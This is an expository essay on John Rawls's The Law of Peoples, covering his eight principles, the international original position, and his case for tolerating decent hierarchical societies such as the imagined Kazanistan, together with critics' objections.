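# Rawls's Law of Peoples and the toleration of decent nonliberal societies

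## What problem was Rawls trying to solve, and in what terms?

John Rawls (1921–2002) was an American political philosopher who taught at Harvard for more than thirty years. Most of his work concerns justice within a single democratic country. His best-known book, *A Theory of Justice* (1971), describes a society of free citizens with equal basic rights and an economy that keeps inequality within fair limits. Late in life he turned to relations between countries. His fullest account of them is *The Law of Peoples* (1999), a short book on the foreign policy of a reasonably just liberal society. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls*, he lost his Christian faith as an infantryman in the Second World War and spoke out against American conduct in Vietnam in the 1960s.

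Rawls uses "Law of Peoples" to mean a set of political principles for judging existing international law and the conduct of governments. The countries that follow these principles in their dealings with one another make up what he calls the Society of Peoples, and much of the book concerns who may belong to it.

Rawls uses "liberal" in a sense wider than any party label. A society is liberal if it guarantees its citizens the familiar constitutional rights, ranks those rights above the general good, and assures everyone enough income and opportunity to make real use of them. Many societies fail this test. Suppose a country attacks nobody, does not enslave or persecute its people, and listens to their complaints, but reserves its highest offices for members of one religion, so its citizens are not equals. Rawls asks how a liberal democracy should respond to such a country.

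A liberal government could press every nonliberal society to change. On this view, such a society fails to treat its members as truly free and equal, so it is always a fit target for some political, economic or, in extreme cases, military sanction, and the long-run aim of liberal foreign policy is a world in which every society is liberal. Alternatively, a liberal government could accept any regime that leaves its neighbours alone, whatever it does at home. Rawls rejects both policies. He thinks the first assumes what it needs to show, that no nonliberal society could be acceptable. He had already ruled out the second in an earlier lecture, *The Law of Peoples* (1993), which does not accept tyrannies and dictatorships as members in good standing. He accepts some nonliberal societies but not others, and calls the acceptable ones "decent".

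Rawls's middle position draws criticism from both sides. Many liberals think he sets the bar for acceptance too low. The philosopher Catherine Audard reports that cultural relativists such as John Gray and Barry Hindess instead object that he applies a liberal paradigm to the whole world.

For Rawls, to tolerate a society is to refrain from sanctions against it and also to recognise it as an equal member of the Society of Peoples, with rights and obligations (p. 59). A government could refrain from sanctions out of weakness or prudence and still regard its neighbour as a pariah. Recognition is harder to justify than restraint, and Rawls addresses the justification to liberal citizens. He considers the perspective of decent societies to check that liberal foreign policy is reasonable from their point of view, and says he is not prescribing principles of justice for them.

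### The original position and the fact of pluralism

Rawls's method is a version of the social contract. He asks what rules people would agree to if nobody could tailor them to his or her own advantage. In an imagined meeting that he calls the original position, representatives settle the basic institutions of a society, each trying to do the best for the citizens she represents. They work behind a "veil of ignorance", meaning that they do not know those citizens' class, talents, religion or idea of a good life. Suppose they must decide whether the state should have an official church. A representative who knew that she spoke for the religious majority might well vote for one. If she cannot tell whether she represents the majority, a small sect or atheists, she has good reason to insist on equal freedom of worship, because an official church would put at risk something her citizens may care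 about more than anything else.

The original position is hypothetical, so the argument cannot rest on anyone's actual agreement. The set-up is meant to capture conditions that "you and I, here and now" regard as fair, and to exclude reasons we think improper, such as "this rule favours people like me". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* accordingly treats it as Rawls's account of the moral point of view. Rawls offers the result as a conjecture. If, on reflection, we cannot endorse the principles, something is wrong with the set-up, and he says there is no guarantee in advance that he has got it right.

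Rawls first applies the original position to a single society, which he treats as closed, meaning that people enter it only by birth and leave it only by death. Many critics found this unrealistic. A chapter also titled *The Law of Peoples*, in a general study of Rawls, compares the assumption to perfect competition in economics, a simplification used to show the basic mechanism and relaxed later. Most obviously, the assumption leaves out foreign policy. To include it, Rawls uses the original position a second time, with representatives of whole peoples.

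Rawls does not let the parties know which religion or philosophy is true and build on that. His reason starts from what he calls the fact of reasonable pluralism. People who are free to think end up with different and incompatible views about God, morality and how to live, even when no one is stupid or acting in bad faith, because the questions are hard and people bring different experiences to them. A devout Catholic, a devout Muslim and an atheist can each reason carefully and never agree. A doctrine does not count as reasonable if its followers would use the police to suppress every rival. Rawls regards the diversity of reasonable views as a normal product of free institutions, and he expects even more of it between societies than within any one of them.

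Each of these broad outlooks is what Rawls calls a comprehensive doctrine, a religious, philosophical or moral view that covers much of life. A political conception of justice deals only with basic political institutions, and it draws on ideas that citizens already share as citizens, such as the idea that they are free and equal. For example, the Catholic Church endorsed religious freedom at the Second Vatican Council in 1965 on the ground of human dignity, while a follower of Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, might defend it as part of moral autonomy. Both grounds belong to comprehensive doctrines. The political conception contains only the right itself, as something citizens owe one another, and each person can connect it with his or her deeper beliefs. When people with different doctrines all endorse the same political conception for their own reasons, Rawls calls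 this an overlapping consensus. He contrasts it with a *modus vivendi*, a truce that lasts only as long as neither side feels strong enough to break it.

A liberal government that respects pluralism at home may not base its laws on Kant's ethics or the Gospels, and Rawls thinks it may not base its foreign policy on them either. It needs reasons that other peoples could accept without first adopting its moral or religious views. Rawls hopes that stable relations among very different peoples can be more than a truce.

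### Peoples instead of states

The parties to the second contract represent peoples, a word Rawls chose over "states" or "nations". He describes a liberal people as having a reasonably just democratic government that answers to its citizens, members who share what the English philosopher John Stuart Mill called "common sympathies" (a readiness to cooperate with each other and live under one government), and a moral nature. His demanding standard for government rules out one that pursues its own bureaucratic ambitions or that large private fortunes covertly steer. In a footnote, he remarks that American campaign finance lets lobbyists in effect write the laws. On common sympathies, he concedes that conquest and migration have mixed populations so thoroughly that few countries share one language and one history. He starts from the simple case and hopes the principles will extend to harder ones.

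Rawls wants to take away two sovereign powers that traditional theory gives states, the right to go to war for reasons of state and the right to do as they like with people inside their borders. International law has restricted both since the Second World War, and Bernstein (2011) points out in *Law of Peoples* that one of Rawls's aims is to supply a rationale for the change. On Rawls's account, a government gets its powers from the Law of Peoples rather than having them inherently. That law allows war only in self-defence (with exceptions for grave violations of human rights) and denies rulers unlimited power at home.

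Rawls explains the moral nature of a people by distinguishing the rational from the reasonable. An agent is rational if it pursues its interests effectively. It is reasonable if it also offers others fair terms and keeps to them, given assurance that the others will do the same, even when it could profit by cheating. States in the realist tradition of international relations theory are only rational. They want territory, glory, converts or relative wealth. Rawls quotes at length the Athenians' speech to Sparta in Thucydides' history, which claims that the stronger always rule the weaker and that people start to talk of right and wrong when they calculate that the odds are against them. Peoples also have interests in security, territory, political independence and the well-being of their citizens, but they pursue these within limits that they would accept from others.

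They also have pride, which could easily cause war. Rawls borrows Jean-Jacques Rousseau's idea of *amour-propre*, a concern for one's standing in the eyes of others, and separates a good form of it from a bad one. A people may take "proper pride" in its history, in the trials it has come through and in its culture, and may insist that other peoples treat it as an equal. This pride is proper because the people grants others the same recognition, and its self-respect does not depend on ranking above them. Wounded or arrogant pride does depend on rank, so one party's satisfaction is another's humiliation. The case for tolerating decent societies relies heavily on this idea, since a people that cares about its standing loses something when others refuse it respect.

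A good deal of this is definition rather than argument. Rawls can attribute moral motives to peoples because he defines them as having such motives, but this doesn't show that any government now in power acts on them. The chapter in the general study acknowledges that a people is "clearly" an idealisation. That is no objection to the method if real societies can come close to the ideal, but if they can't, a law for peoples will apply to few societies.

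### Five kinds of society, and two parts of a theory

Not every society is a people. Rawls sorts them into five kinds:

1. Liberal peoples, which have constitutional democratic governments of the sort described above.
2. Decent peoples, which are not liberal but are peaceful, honour human rights and give their members a substantial role in political decisions. He describes only one variety, decent hierarchical peoples, whose members take part through groups and not as equal citizens, and he leaves room for others.
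3. Outlaw states, which refuse to comply with the Law of Peoples.
4. Burdened societies, whose history, resources or culture make a liberal or decent regime hard or impossible to achieve.
5. Benevolent absolutisms, which honour human rights but deny their members any meaningful political role.

Rawls calls both liberal and decent peoples "well-ordered". Neither wealth nor religion decides which kind a society belongs to, and a well-ordered people may be fairly poor. The boundaries between the kinds are not always clear. A state that oppresses a minority as a matter of policy counts as an outlaw even if it threatens no neighbour, although the word suggests aggression. Rawls says on page 4 that benevolent absolutisms honour human rights, but on page 63 that they honour "most" of them. He admits that the scheme simplifies a great deal.

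The five kinds of society fall under two parts of the theory. Ideal theory assumes that everyone is willing to comply with the principles and that no famine, state collapse or similar condition prevents them from doing so. Nonideal theory drops these assumptions to deal with outlaw states, which are unwilling to comply, and burdened societies, whose unfavourable conditions prevent them from complying. Rawls does the ideal part first because policy for a bad world needs a target by which to judge progress.

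Rawls places decent peoples in ideal theory, alongside liberal ones, rather than in nonideal theory as an imperfection to put up with for now. He says that the aim of the Law of Peoples is fully achieved once every society has a liberal *or* a decent regime. He believes that liberal democracy is the better form of society and hopes that decent peoples may come to see its advantages, but their place in the Society of Peoples does not depend on their doing so. Much of the later dispute over the book concerns his decision to include decent peoples in ideal theory.

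Rawls calls the world in which this aim is achieved a "realistic utopia". He says political philosophy is realistically utopian when it "extends what are ordinarily thought to be the limits of practicable political possibility". Following Rousseau, he takes men as they are and laws as they might be. His approach is realistic because it relies on actual human psychology and on principles that governments could apply, and utopian because those principles are moral and do not just reflect the balance of power. It rests on his claim about history that the great evils, from unjust war and religious persecution to starvation and mass murder, follow from political injustice and will eventually disappear once just or at least decent institutions have removed its gravest forms.

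Rawls knew that this sounds naive. The British historian E. H. Carr blamed utopian thinking for some of the errors that led to the Second World War, and Rawls answers that his proposal limits the use of power rather than wishing power away. To those who think that Auschwitz refutes all such hopes, he replies that despair would give the perpetrators another victory. Neither reply shows that the utopia is feasible, and he does not claim that it does. He says that what exists does not determine the limits of what is possible, so one has to argue by conjecture. He claims only that such a world could exist somewhere at some time, and thinks this is enough to save political effort from cynicism.

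### From 1971 to 1999

The idea took nearly three decades to reach its final form. In section 58 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls already imagines representatives of nations meeting behind a veil of ignorance, but only to judge the aims and conduct of war. The national interest they defend is a moral one, preserving their own just institutions, and this is a first sketch of what Rawls later called a people.

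He returned to the subject in an Oxford Amnesty Lecture on 12 February 1993, which was published that year. In the preface to the book, Rawls says he was never satisfied with the lecture. A single lecture could not cover so much, he had not fully developed what he did cover, and readers could misinterpret it. In a footnote, he says that the philosopher Peter Jones had misinterpreted his account of human rights. In the lecture, Rawls calls the acceptable nonliberal societies "well-ordered and just" and says they have a "just consultation hierarchy". In the book, he calls them "decent" and stresses that they are not as just as liberal ones. He does not list the older wording among his reasons for rewriting, but it could easily lead readers to think he saw nothing wrong with these societies.

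Rawls started the rewriting from three seminars at Princeton in April 1995 and finished it in 1997–98. He had the text printed with an essay on public reason, the practice of arguing about basic political questions in terms that fellow citizens of other faiths could accept. He paired them because he wanted peoples to argue with one another in a similar way. The people he thanked for comments on the drafts included Thomas Pogge and Charles Beitz, two of his most persistent critics.

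Both are cosmopolitans, and theirs is the main rival view. Cosmopolitans hold that individual persons, wherever they live, are the ultimate units of concern in global justice, and that borders matter only so far as they serve persons. Their position is a liberal one, and they can claim to share Rawls's starting point. If respect for free and equal persons grounds justice at home, they see no reason for it to stop at the border. They would hold one original position for all the people of the world, and would expect it to yield equal liberal rights for everyone and limits on global inequality. Rawls is concerned with the justice of societies, and once each has just or decent institutions, he sees no further reason to narrow the gap in wealth between them. Beitz (2000), in *Rawls's Law of peoples*, treats the book as a powerful challenge to his own side, since Rawls would undercut the cosmopolitan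 case if he could reach much the same policies from more conservative premises, though nobody can tell how far the two views agree in practice until a cosmopolitan theory exists in equal detail. In the 1993 lecture, Rawls had acknowledged that it was not initially clear where to begin. He began with domestic society because he had already worked out that part, and because peoples with their own governments exist all over the world and would have to find any principles acceptable.

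## What does the Law of Peoples say, and how does Rawls derive it?

The principles that Rawls expects peoples everywhere to accept are mostly old ones. Rawls takes them from the history and practice of international law, and he cites books by J. L. Brierly and Terry Nardin that contain similar lists. On page 37 he states eight:

1. Peoples are free and independent, and other peoples must respect this. A people may not annex its neighbour or run it through a puppet government.
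2. Peoples must keep their treaties and other undertakings, even when breaking one would pay.
3. Peoples are equal and are parties to the agreements that bind them. Two great powers may not settle a small country's borders without it.
4. Peoples must not intervene in one another's affairs.
5. Peoples may fight in self-defence, which includes defending an ally, but may not start a war for territory, religion or glory.
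6. Peoples must honour human rights. Rawls means a short list of urgent ones, such as freedom from slavery, and they limit what a government may do to its own members.
7. Peoples must observe limits on how they fight. Above all they may not attack civilians directly, except in a "supreme emergency" such as Britain's when it stood alone against Hitler.
8. Peoples must help others whose unfavourable conditions prevent them from having a just or decent regime.

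Rawls admits that the list is incomplete and that parts of it are superfluous in a society of well-ordered peoples. Nobody there violates human rights or wages war, so the sixth and seventh principles matter only while other kinds of regime exist. Non-intervention suits a well-ordered world but fails where wars and grave abuses are common. A people that violates human rights cannot appeal to its independence to escape condemnation or, in grave cases, coercive intervention. A people also may not secede in order to subjugate others. On Rawls's account, the American South had no right to leave the Union in 1860–61 because it left to preserve slavery. He calls the duty to assist "especially controversial". In *John Rawls on International Justice*, a review of the book, Kreide (2002) regards the addition of social justice as the greatest change from the 1993 version.

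### What the representatives know and want

To derive these principles, Rawls uses the original position again, at first with representatives of liberal peoples only. Behind the veil of ignorance, a representative does not know the size of her people's territory or population, its strength compared with other peoples, its natural resources or how far its economy has developed. She does know that her society is liberal, and therefore that its conditions are good enough for constitutional democracy.

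The representative of a liberal people must protect its independence, territory and security, its free culture and civil liberties, the well-being of its citizens, and its self-respect as a people. In the domestic case, the parties seek primary goods, such as rights, opportunities and income, because citizens need these whatever they believe in. A liberal people has no religion or philosophy of its own, although its citizens do, so Rawls derives its interests from its political conception of justice.

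Suppose the representatives are drafting rules for trade. One who knew that she spoke for a dominant economy would have reason to oppose a ban on cartels. If she doesn't know whether she represents a dominant economy or a small exporter, she will accept rules that keep markets open and competitive. Rawls thinks the parties would reason in the same way about a cooperative bank and a Confederation of Peoples, his name for an idealised United Nations. They start from equality but accept some inequalities that serve everyone, such as larger dues for larger peoples. If these organisations distribute their benefits unfairly, peoples must correct the result.

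Rawls says that utilitarian principles are "not even candidates" for the Law of Peoples (p. 60), although in the domestic case he had treated them as serious rivals and argued against them at length. Classical utilitarianism favours whatever produces the greatest total well-being, no matter who receives it. Suppose a dam would bring cheap power to forty million people in one country and flood the farmland of a small neighbour. If the gains are larger than the losses, a utilitarian approves the dam even if the neighbour objects. Rawls replies that no people with its own government will accept, as a first principle, that benefits to another people can outweigh hardships imposed on itself (p. 40).

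The veil alone does not support this conclusion. A representative who cannot tell whether her people would gain or lose from the dam might think the utilitarian rule a good bet. She would reject it only if her people cares more about equal standing than about its expected gains. Rawls does say that well-ordered peoples insist on equality among themselves, but he builds this into his description of peoples rather than deriving it from the veil.

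### Interpretations instead of rival theories

The parties in *A Theory of Justice* choose from a menu of theories, but the international parties are given only the eight principles. They reflect on the advantages of these principles and "see no reason to depart from them or to propose alternatives" (p. 41). Rawls contends that the eight are superior to any others, but the only rival he tests in any detail is the old doctrine that a state may go to war to advance its interests. He thinks liberal peoples would reject this doctrine because they have nothing to go to war about.

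The parties debate how to interpret the principles, including how grave an abuse must be to justify intervention and whether self-defence covers an alliance. Rawls has them decide according to their peoples' interests. They restrict war to self-defence, understood to allow collective security, and their concern for human rights leads them to limit a government's power over its own members. Rawls accepts that reasonable parties could settle such matters differently, so in a footnote he refers to a family of reasonable Laws of Peoples rather than a single one.

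Still, the original position has a smaller role in the Law of Peoples than in Rawls's domestic theory. Chen, in *Rawls and the Global Original Position*, counts the selection of guiding principles from the original position as one of three major features of Rawls's theory of justice, and the international version keeps only a reduced form of it. The veil of ignorance matters for trade rules and dues, since a representative who knew her country's size might vote differently. It hardly matters for the ban on aggressive war, because on Rawls's description even a liberal people that knew it was the strongest in the world would have no wish for conquest. In that case the original position mainly sets out what follows from his description of peoples, so that readers can decide whether they agree. Rawls doesn't claim much more for it, and says he would welcome other ways of reaching the same law.

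One recent interpretation would explain why Rawls does not offer a menu of alternative principles. *A modern theodicy* (2025) reads the book as a secular version of the religious project of reconciling faith with the existence of evil. On this reading, Rawls wants to show that the great evils of history do not condemn humankind, and he looks for signs that the social world leaves room for justice. He would then care more about showing convincingly that peoples could accept and keep fair terms than about proving his terms better than every alternative. This may well be right about his motives, but it does not explain why liberal peoples would stop at these eight principles.

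Kreide thinks liberal representatives would go further if they really deliberated on their own. She argues that they would favour principles they had already accepted at home, including political rights for everyone, wider freedom of speech and an international version of the difference principle, Rawls's rule that economic inequalities must benefit the worst off. If they hold back so that decent societies can also agree, they are already taking those societies into account, and a single meeting of all the representatives would be enough.

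Rawls's wording supports Kreide on the second point. His liberal parties ask which norms they want "both among themselves and with nonliberal peoples" (p. 42). He keeps two rounds because he is working out a liberal foreign policy and then checking it from the decent peoples' point of view. He partly answers her first point in a footnote about European union. If Belgium and the Netherlands chose to merge, their voters could adopt the difference principle for the new society. So some liberal peoples may bind themselves more closely than the eight principles require. But Kreide wants an ideal for liberal peoples in general, and Rawls doesn't offer them one beyond the law they share with decent peoples.

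### Would decent peoples agree?

Rawls counts three uses of the original position (p. 70). Liberal societies use it twice, once to settle domestic justice and once to settle their relations with each other. Decent hierarchical peoples use it only for international relations, because the domestic version presupposes free and equal citizens and their societies do not regard members that way. Rawls never claims that the members of such a society would choose its institutions behind a veil of ignorance. Anyone who might turn out to belong to a religion barred from high office would have good reason to reject those institutions. He judges the society's domestic order by whether it meets certain conditions of decency and does not derive it.

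At the international meeting, a liberal representative therefore defends interests that a fair procedure has already shaped. The representative of a decent people defends that people's good as its common good idea of justice defines it, along with any inequalities that idea allows.

Rawls argues in a single paragraph (p. 69) that decent representatives would adopt the same eight principles. From the premise that decent peoples do not wage aggressive war, he infers that their representatives respect other peoples' civic order and accept an equal place in the original position as fair. By itself this inference is weak, because a country can leave its neighbours alone while regarding them as heathens of lower standing. But Rawls has already defined a decent people as one that respects the political and social order of other societies, including their religious and civil liberties (p. 64). With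 that definition the inference holds, although the definition nearly assumes the conclusion.

The representatives also want to protect their members' human rights and good, and to keep their society secure and independent. These aims explain most of the principles, including independence, non-intervention, self-defence and human rights, but they don't settle how much intervention the principles permit. A decent people with memories of colonial rule might honour human rights at home and still want a much stricter ban on intervention than liberal peoples do. Since the representatives choose among interpretations of the principles, they need to agree on more than the wording, and on page 69 Rawls argues only for the wording. Later he says that decent peoples, like liberal ones, refuse to tolerate outlaw states because such states are aggressive and dangerous (p. 81). That reason does not apply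 to a weak regime that abuses only its own people, a case he leaves to nonideal theory.

Rawls then says that decent representatives care about the benefits of trade and accept the idea of assistance in time of need. His definition supports the claim about trade, since decent peoples must pursue their ends through "diplomacy and trade and other ways of peace", but the definition doesn't mention assistance. Sending food in a famine is also a much smaller commitment than the eighth principle, which requires help until the other society can sustain a just or decent regime. So I would not be surprised if a decent people accepted the smaller commitment and refused the larger one.

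Finally, Rawls concludes that members of decent societies would accept both the original position as fair between peoples and the principles that come out of it. Chen distinguishes accepting a principle from accepting the original position as a procedure, and uses the distinction to defend a single original position for everyone in the world against Rawls's objections. The distinction also applies here. A religious people might keep its treaties because scripture commands it, and find the idea of choosing rules behind a veil foreign. This is not a problem for Rawls, because he consults decent peoples to make sure that liberal foreign policy is reasonable from their point of view, and their agreement to the principles is enough for that. Kreide objects that decent peoples add nothing to the law and simply comply with what liberal peoples have drawn up. She is right that liberal peoples draw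 up the law first, and that order fits a book about the foreign policy of liberal societies.

### Stability for the right reasons

The agreement behind the veil of ignorance is hypothetical, so Rawls also has to explain why actual peoples would keep it. He contrasts two kinds of stability. Under a balance of forces, each side obeys the rules because breaking them would leave it worse off. Two rival states with equal armies may respect a border treaty for decades, until one of them acquires a decisive weapon. Under what Rawls calls stability for the right reasons, they respect the border because they have come to accept the rule as just, so neither gains a motive to break it when their relative strength changes. Rawls doesn't require selfless motives. Peoples also find the rules advantageous, and he says only that stability rests "in part" on allegiance to the law (p. 45).

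Peoples acquire this allegiance through what Rawls calls moral learning. After they have kept the law for some time and each sees that the others intend to keep it, they begin to trust one another. They notice that the rules benefit them and gradually treat those rules as an ideal of conduct. His historical model is religious toleration, which began as a truce between hostile faiths and later became a moral principle. He concedes that people learn such attitudes best through institutions they share every day, so the learning weakens as distances and cultural differences grow. In his view this limits what the Law of Peoples can sensibly contain (p. 112), which is a further reason to keep the list short.

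Rawls conjectures that the process works, but says history must confirm it. His main evidence is that established democracies have not fought one another since 1800. He explains this with Raymond Aron's idea of "peace by satisfaction", in contrast to peace based on power or impotence. Liberal peoples have no state religion to spread and no ruling nobility in search of glory, and they can get what they lack through trade. This explanation doesn't carry over easily to decent peoples, which may have both a state religion and a hierarchy. For them Rawls relies on his definition of a decent people, which requires it to be peaceful.

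Kreide argues that the agreement is only a *modus vivendi*. Rawls now counts disagreement about equality, political participation and free speech as reasonable, and she thinks an agreement across such deep differences can only be a bargain, which will fall apart when power shifts. This confuses how much the parties agree on with why they keep the agreement. Two peoples can uphold a ban on aggressive war on principle while disagreeing about elections, and the veil of ignorance keeps bargaining strength from shaping the terms. Her objection is stronger as a doubt about motives, since Rawls has shown much less about why a decent people would stay loyal to the law than about why a liberal one would.

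Rawls says that he follows Immanuel Kant, whose *Perpetual Peace* (1795) proposed a league of peace between states. He shares Kant's fear that a world government would become either a global despotism or a fragile empire torn by civil strife. Unlike Kant, he says, he does not deduce his principles from a conception of practical reason. Chen (2025), in *The peace theories of Rawls and Kant*, argues that the two differ more than Rawls suggests. On Chen's reading, Kant's global basic structure is legal and involves rights, laws and a division of sovereignty between levels, whereas Rawls's is moral and concerns nations' attitudes toward one another. Chen adds that Kant justifies his scheme on universalist grounds that amount to a global original position, while Rawls justifies his to collectives. In Chen's account, Kant wants to bring international relations under law, while Rawls offers a modified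 democratic peace theory that seeks peace through better government within each country.

If Chen is right, peace on Rawls's account depends mainly on the character of the peoples who keep it. Rawls's description of mutual respect as an essential part of the basic structure of the Society of Peoples (p. 62) supports this. But the contrast with Kant is a little too sharp, because Rawls also says that acceptance of the law is not sufficient by itself and that peoples need new institutions to restrain outlaw states (p. 48). His Confederation of Peoples may condemn abuses, impose sanctions and in grave cases intervene, mostly against regimes that break the law. Well-ordered peoples may also join closer regional federations, and Rawls mentions the European Community (p. 70). But he favours a loose or confederative form for the Society of Peoples as a whole (p. 61), so no common government could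 hold its members to their terms if the trust between them failed.

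## What makes a nonliberal society decent?

Whom Rawls admits to the Society of Peoples matters because the Society relies heavily on its members' character. He sets two conditions for a decent hierarchical people (pp. 64–67). First, the society has no aggressive aims. Second, its legal system secures human rights for all members, imposes real moral duties on everyone in the territory, and has officials who sincerely and not unreasonably believe that the law serves a common good. Liberal democracies meet both conditions, but nonliberal societies can too.

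"Hierarchical" here refers to unequal political rights, not to social class or a gap between rich and poor. Idris (2020), in *Islam, Rawls, and the Disciplinary Limits of Late Twentieth-Century Liberal Philosophy*, reports from Rawls's archive that a correspondent, John Mikhail, advised him in 1995 to write "non-liberal" instead because liberal societies are often hierarchical in the ordinary sense, but Rawls kept "hierarchical".

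### Peace abroad and law at home

A decent people may have an official religion that shapes its laws, and it may want that religion to spread. Its government could train missionaries and pay for schools in neighbouring countries that permit them without violating Rawls's first condition, since the neighbours remain independent and their citizens can ignore the missionaries. Arming fellow believers for a revolt would violate it. Rawls contrasts decent peoples with the leading European states of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, which fought over religion. Because the condition concerns a society's aims, a state that keeps the peace only until its army is strong enough to attack would presumably fail it too.

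Within a decent society, the law must first secure the human rights on Rawls's short list, including enough freedom of conscience for people to practise their religion. Rawls's example of a society that fails this requirement is a slave society, whose economy runs on commands backed by force. He says it lacks the idea of social cooperation, even if its masters believe they are benevolent.

The requirement that the law impose genuine moral duties comes from the American legal philosopher Philip Soper. *Obligation and Mutual Respect* (Fischer, 1985), a review of Soper's *A Theory of Law*, introduces the problem by comparing a mugger with a tax collector. Both take our money whether we like it or not, but most of us think we owe the tax collector some respect and the mugger none. Soper's explanation is that having some legal system is better than having none, and that the people in charge are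 trying in good faith to govern justly. Similarly, he says, a child has reason to obey a parent because the child can see that someone has to run the family and that this parent is trying to do it for everyone's good, even if a particular order is mistaken.

A person can have a duty to obey a law she disagrees with. According to *Soper, Philip* (2015), an entry in a reference work on Rawls, Soper thinks citizens have reason to respect the law even when they could reasonably reject the officials' idea of justice. This view helps Rawls, who needs to explain how a Christian might have a real duty to pay taxes to a Muslim state without sharing its religion.

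As Fischer notes, Soper's theory also implies that a gang of robbers could become a legal system that people ought to obey, if it held a monopoly of force, kept order and sincerely believed that it ruled justly. Rawls avoids this consequence by requiring that the officials' belief be "not unreasonable" as well as sincere. He holds that if a state systematically violates human rights, no reasonable judge could think its law follows a common good idea of justice, one that assigns those rights to everyone. He treats the requirement as a standard that liberals can apply to foreign societies, not as part of the definition of law, because he does not want to argue that the slaveholding American South had no legal system.

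Sincerity is hard to observe because a cynical judge can feign it. Rawls looks for evidence of it in officials' good faith and their willingness to defend the law publicly in court. A government that tried its critics in secret would therefore have trouble showing that it was decent, even if its judges were sincere.

### The consultation hierarchy

A common good idea of justice is different from a common aim. A religious society might aim to become a great centre of learning by spending heavily on its seminaries. Rawls allows it to pursue this aim, but only within the limits of a procedure that protects members' rights and takes account of their interests. He calls this procedure a decent consultation hierarchy (pp. 71–72). It consists of a family of representative bodies, and every person belongs to a group represented by one of them.

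Suppose the government decides to close all markets on the holy day of the official religion, and traders from a religious minority object through their representatives. Officials must take the objection seriously and answer it on its merits. They can't dismiss the traders as too ignorant to understand public affairs, because Rawls regards that as the mark of a paternalistic regime. The traders may protest again if they explain why they are still dissatisfied, and the government must then give them a fuller reply. But it may still close the markets, because the traders have neither a veto nor an equal share in the final decision.

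Rawls knows that a ruler can consult people for worse purposes. In a footnote about Islamic political institutions, he remarks that a caliph often consulted his subjects to obtain a commitment of loyalty or to find out how strong the opposition was. In a decent consultation hierarchy, by contrast, the government must reply to objections, and its replies can change policy.

Rawls takes from the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel (1770–1831) an argument that a decent society might give for representing people through groups, when a liberal society gives each citizen a vote. Hegel objected that a plan for direct elections in the kingdom of Württemberg brought citizens to the polls as isolated atoms, qualified only by age and property. On this view, people who vote as individuals tend to think about their private economic concerns, while those who vote within an estate or association consider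 the wider interests of political life. Rawls reports the argument without endorsing it, and it is open to doubt, since a guild can be as selfish as a single merchant. He adds that Hegel nevertheless sided with the king's liberal constitution against the conservative estates. Idris shows that this part of the theory is older than Rawls's interest in Islamic consultation. Rawls drew on the same section of Hegel's *Philosophy of Right* for the 1993 lecture, and his file of articles on consultation in Islam dates from about 1994.

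Representing people through groups can also leave some of them out. For example, a council of elders might claim to speak for a village while ignoring its women. For women and others whose human rights a society has long violated, Rawls suggests that most members of the bodies representing them should be people who suffered the violations (p. 75). He offers this as one step that "may" help, but he insists that the procedure stop all such violations.

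Rawls permits dissent as long as it stays within the basic framework of the common good idea of justice. Jenkins (2005), in *Being Liberal Abroad*, takes this to mean that dissenters argue from their society's own principles and texts. She compares them to the Muslim Women's League, an American organisation that argues for women's equality from within Islam. Jenkins thinks those who reject the framework itself can only emigrate. Rawls is less definite. He says on page 61 that dissent may gradually change a people's common good idea of justice, so some dissenters must be able to challenge the framework and stay. He doesn't explain how far they may go, or what the government may do to someone who demands a secular state. Since his list of human rights includes freedom of thought, the government presumably may not jail such a person for holding that opinion.

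### Kazanistan

The book's one worked example is an imaginary Muslim country called Kazanistan (pp. 75–78). Idris found that Rawls invented it in March 1998, during the final revisions. Rawls meant it to show that a decent government could work, provided its rulers do not become corrupt by favouring the rich or enjoying power for its own sake.

In Kazanistan there is no separation of mosque and state, and only Muslims can hold the highest political and judicial offices. Members of other religions may worship without fear and have most other civic rights, and the government encourages them to maintain their own cultural life. These minorities have lived there for generations, as a result of old conquests or of immigration that the people allowed. Muslims do not treat them as inferiors in public or social life. The rulers opened the army to minorities, including its senior commands, because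 they believe that people naturally want to be loyal to the country of their birth and will be unless it mistreats them. In Rawls's story the policy has succeeded, and the minorities have supported the government in times of danger.

Rawls gives the rulers religious reasons for all this. Their theologians interpret *jihad* as a spiritual and moral struggle rather than a military one. They also believe that God willed the differences between religions and that only God may punish wrong belief. Rawls found these ideas in the work of Roy Mottahedeh, a historian of Islam, and cites the Ottoman Empire's toleration of Jews and Christians as a precedent. Because the rulers' toleration follows from their faith, they have no motive to abandon it when the minorities become weaker.

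Kazanistan has a consultation hierarchy that follows six guidelines fairly closely:

1. The rulers must consult all groups.
2. Each member of the people must belong to a group.
3. The body that represents a group must include at least some of its own members, who know and share its fundamental interests.
4. The rulers, who make the final decision, must weigh the views of every body they consult, and officials must explain and justify the decision if asked.
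5. The decision should follow the country's special priorities, one of which is to build a decent and rational Muslim people that respects its religious minorities.
6. These priorities must fit into an overall scheme of cooperation whose terms are fair and explicit.

Rawls expects non-Muslims to care less about some of the priorities than Muslims do, but conjectures that both groups will regard them as significant. The representatives can also meet in assemblies, where they raise objections to government policy and hear the replies.

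Two of Rawls's remarks about influence in Kazanistan do not fit together well. On page 75 he says that only Muslims can hold the upper positions "and influence the government's main decisions and policies". On page 77 he says that consultation with each body may influence the outcome, and some of those bodies represent non-Muslims. He may mean that only Muslims exert influence by holding office, while others exert it by being consulted. If he meant the first remark literally, consultation with the minorities would be a formality, and Kazanistan would fail his own test of decency.

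Rawls uses the position of women to show that consultation can lead to reform. He imagines that dissent in Kazanistan has led to important reforms in women's rights and role, after the judges agreed that existing norms were inconsistent with the society's common good idea of justice. Idris reports that in 1994 Rawls wrote "NO" in the margin of a summary of Fernando Tesón's complaint that Rawls's theory seemed to allow the oppression of women. But Rawls never says what Kazanistan's old norms were. If they violated women's human rights, Kazanistan was not decent until the reform, and the example shows how a society becomes decent. If they were unequal but did not violate those rights, Kazanistan was already decent, and the reform gave women more than decency requires.

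Rawls concludes that something like Kazanistan is "the best we can realistically—and coherently—hope for" (p. 78). In *From Utopia to Kazanistan*, Tasioulas (2002) rejects this as defeatist and gives reasons to hope for more. Taken literally, Rawls's claim also conflicts with his hope that decent peoples will come to see the advantages of liberal institutions. It makes more sense if he means that something like Kazanistan is the best we can hope for from a society that keeps an official religion in power.

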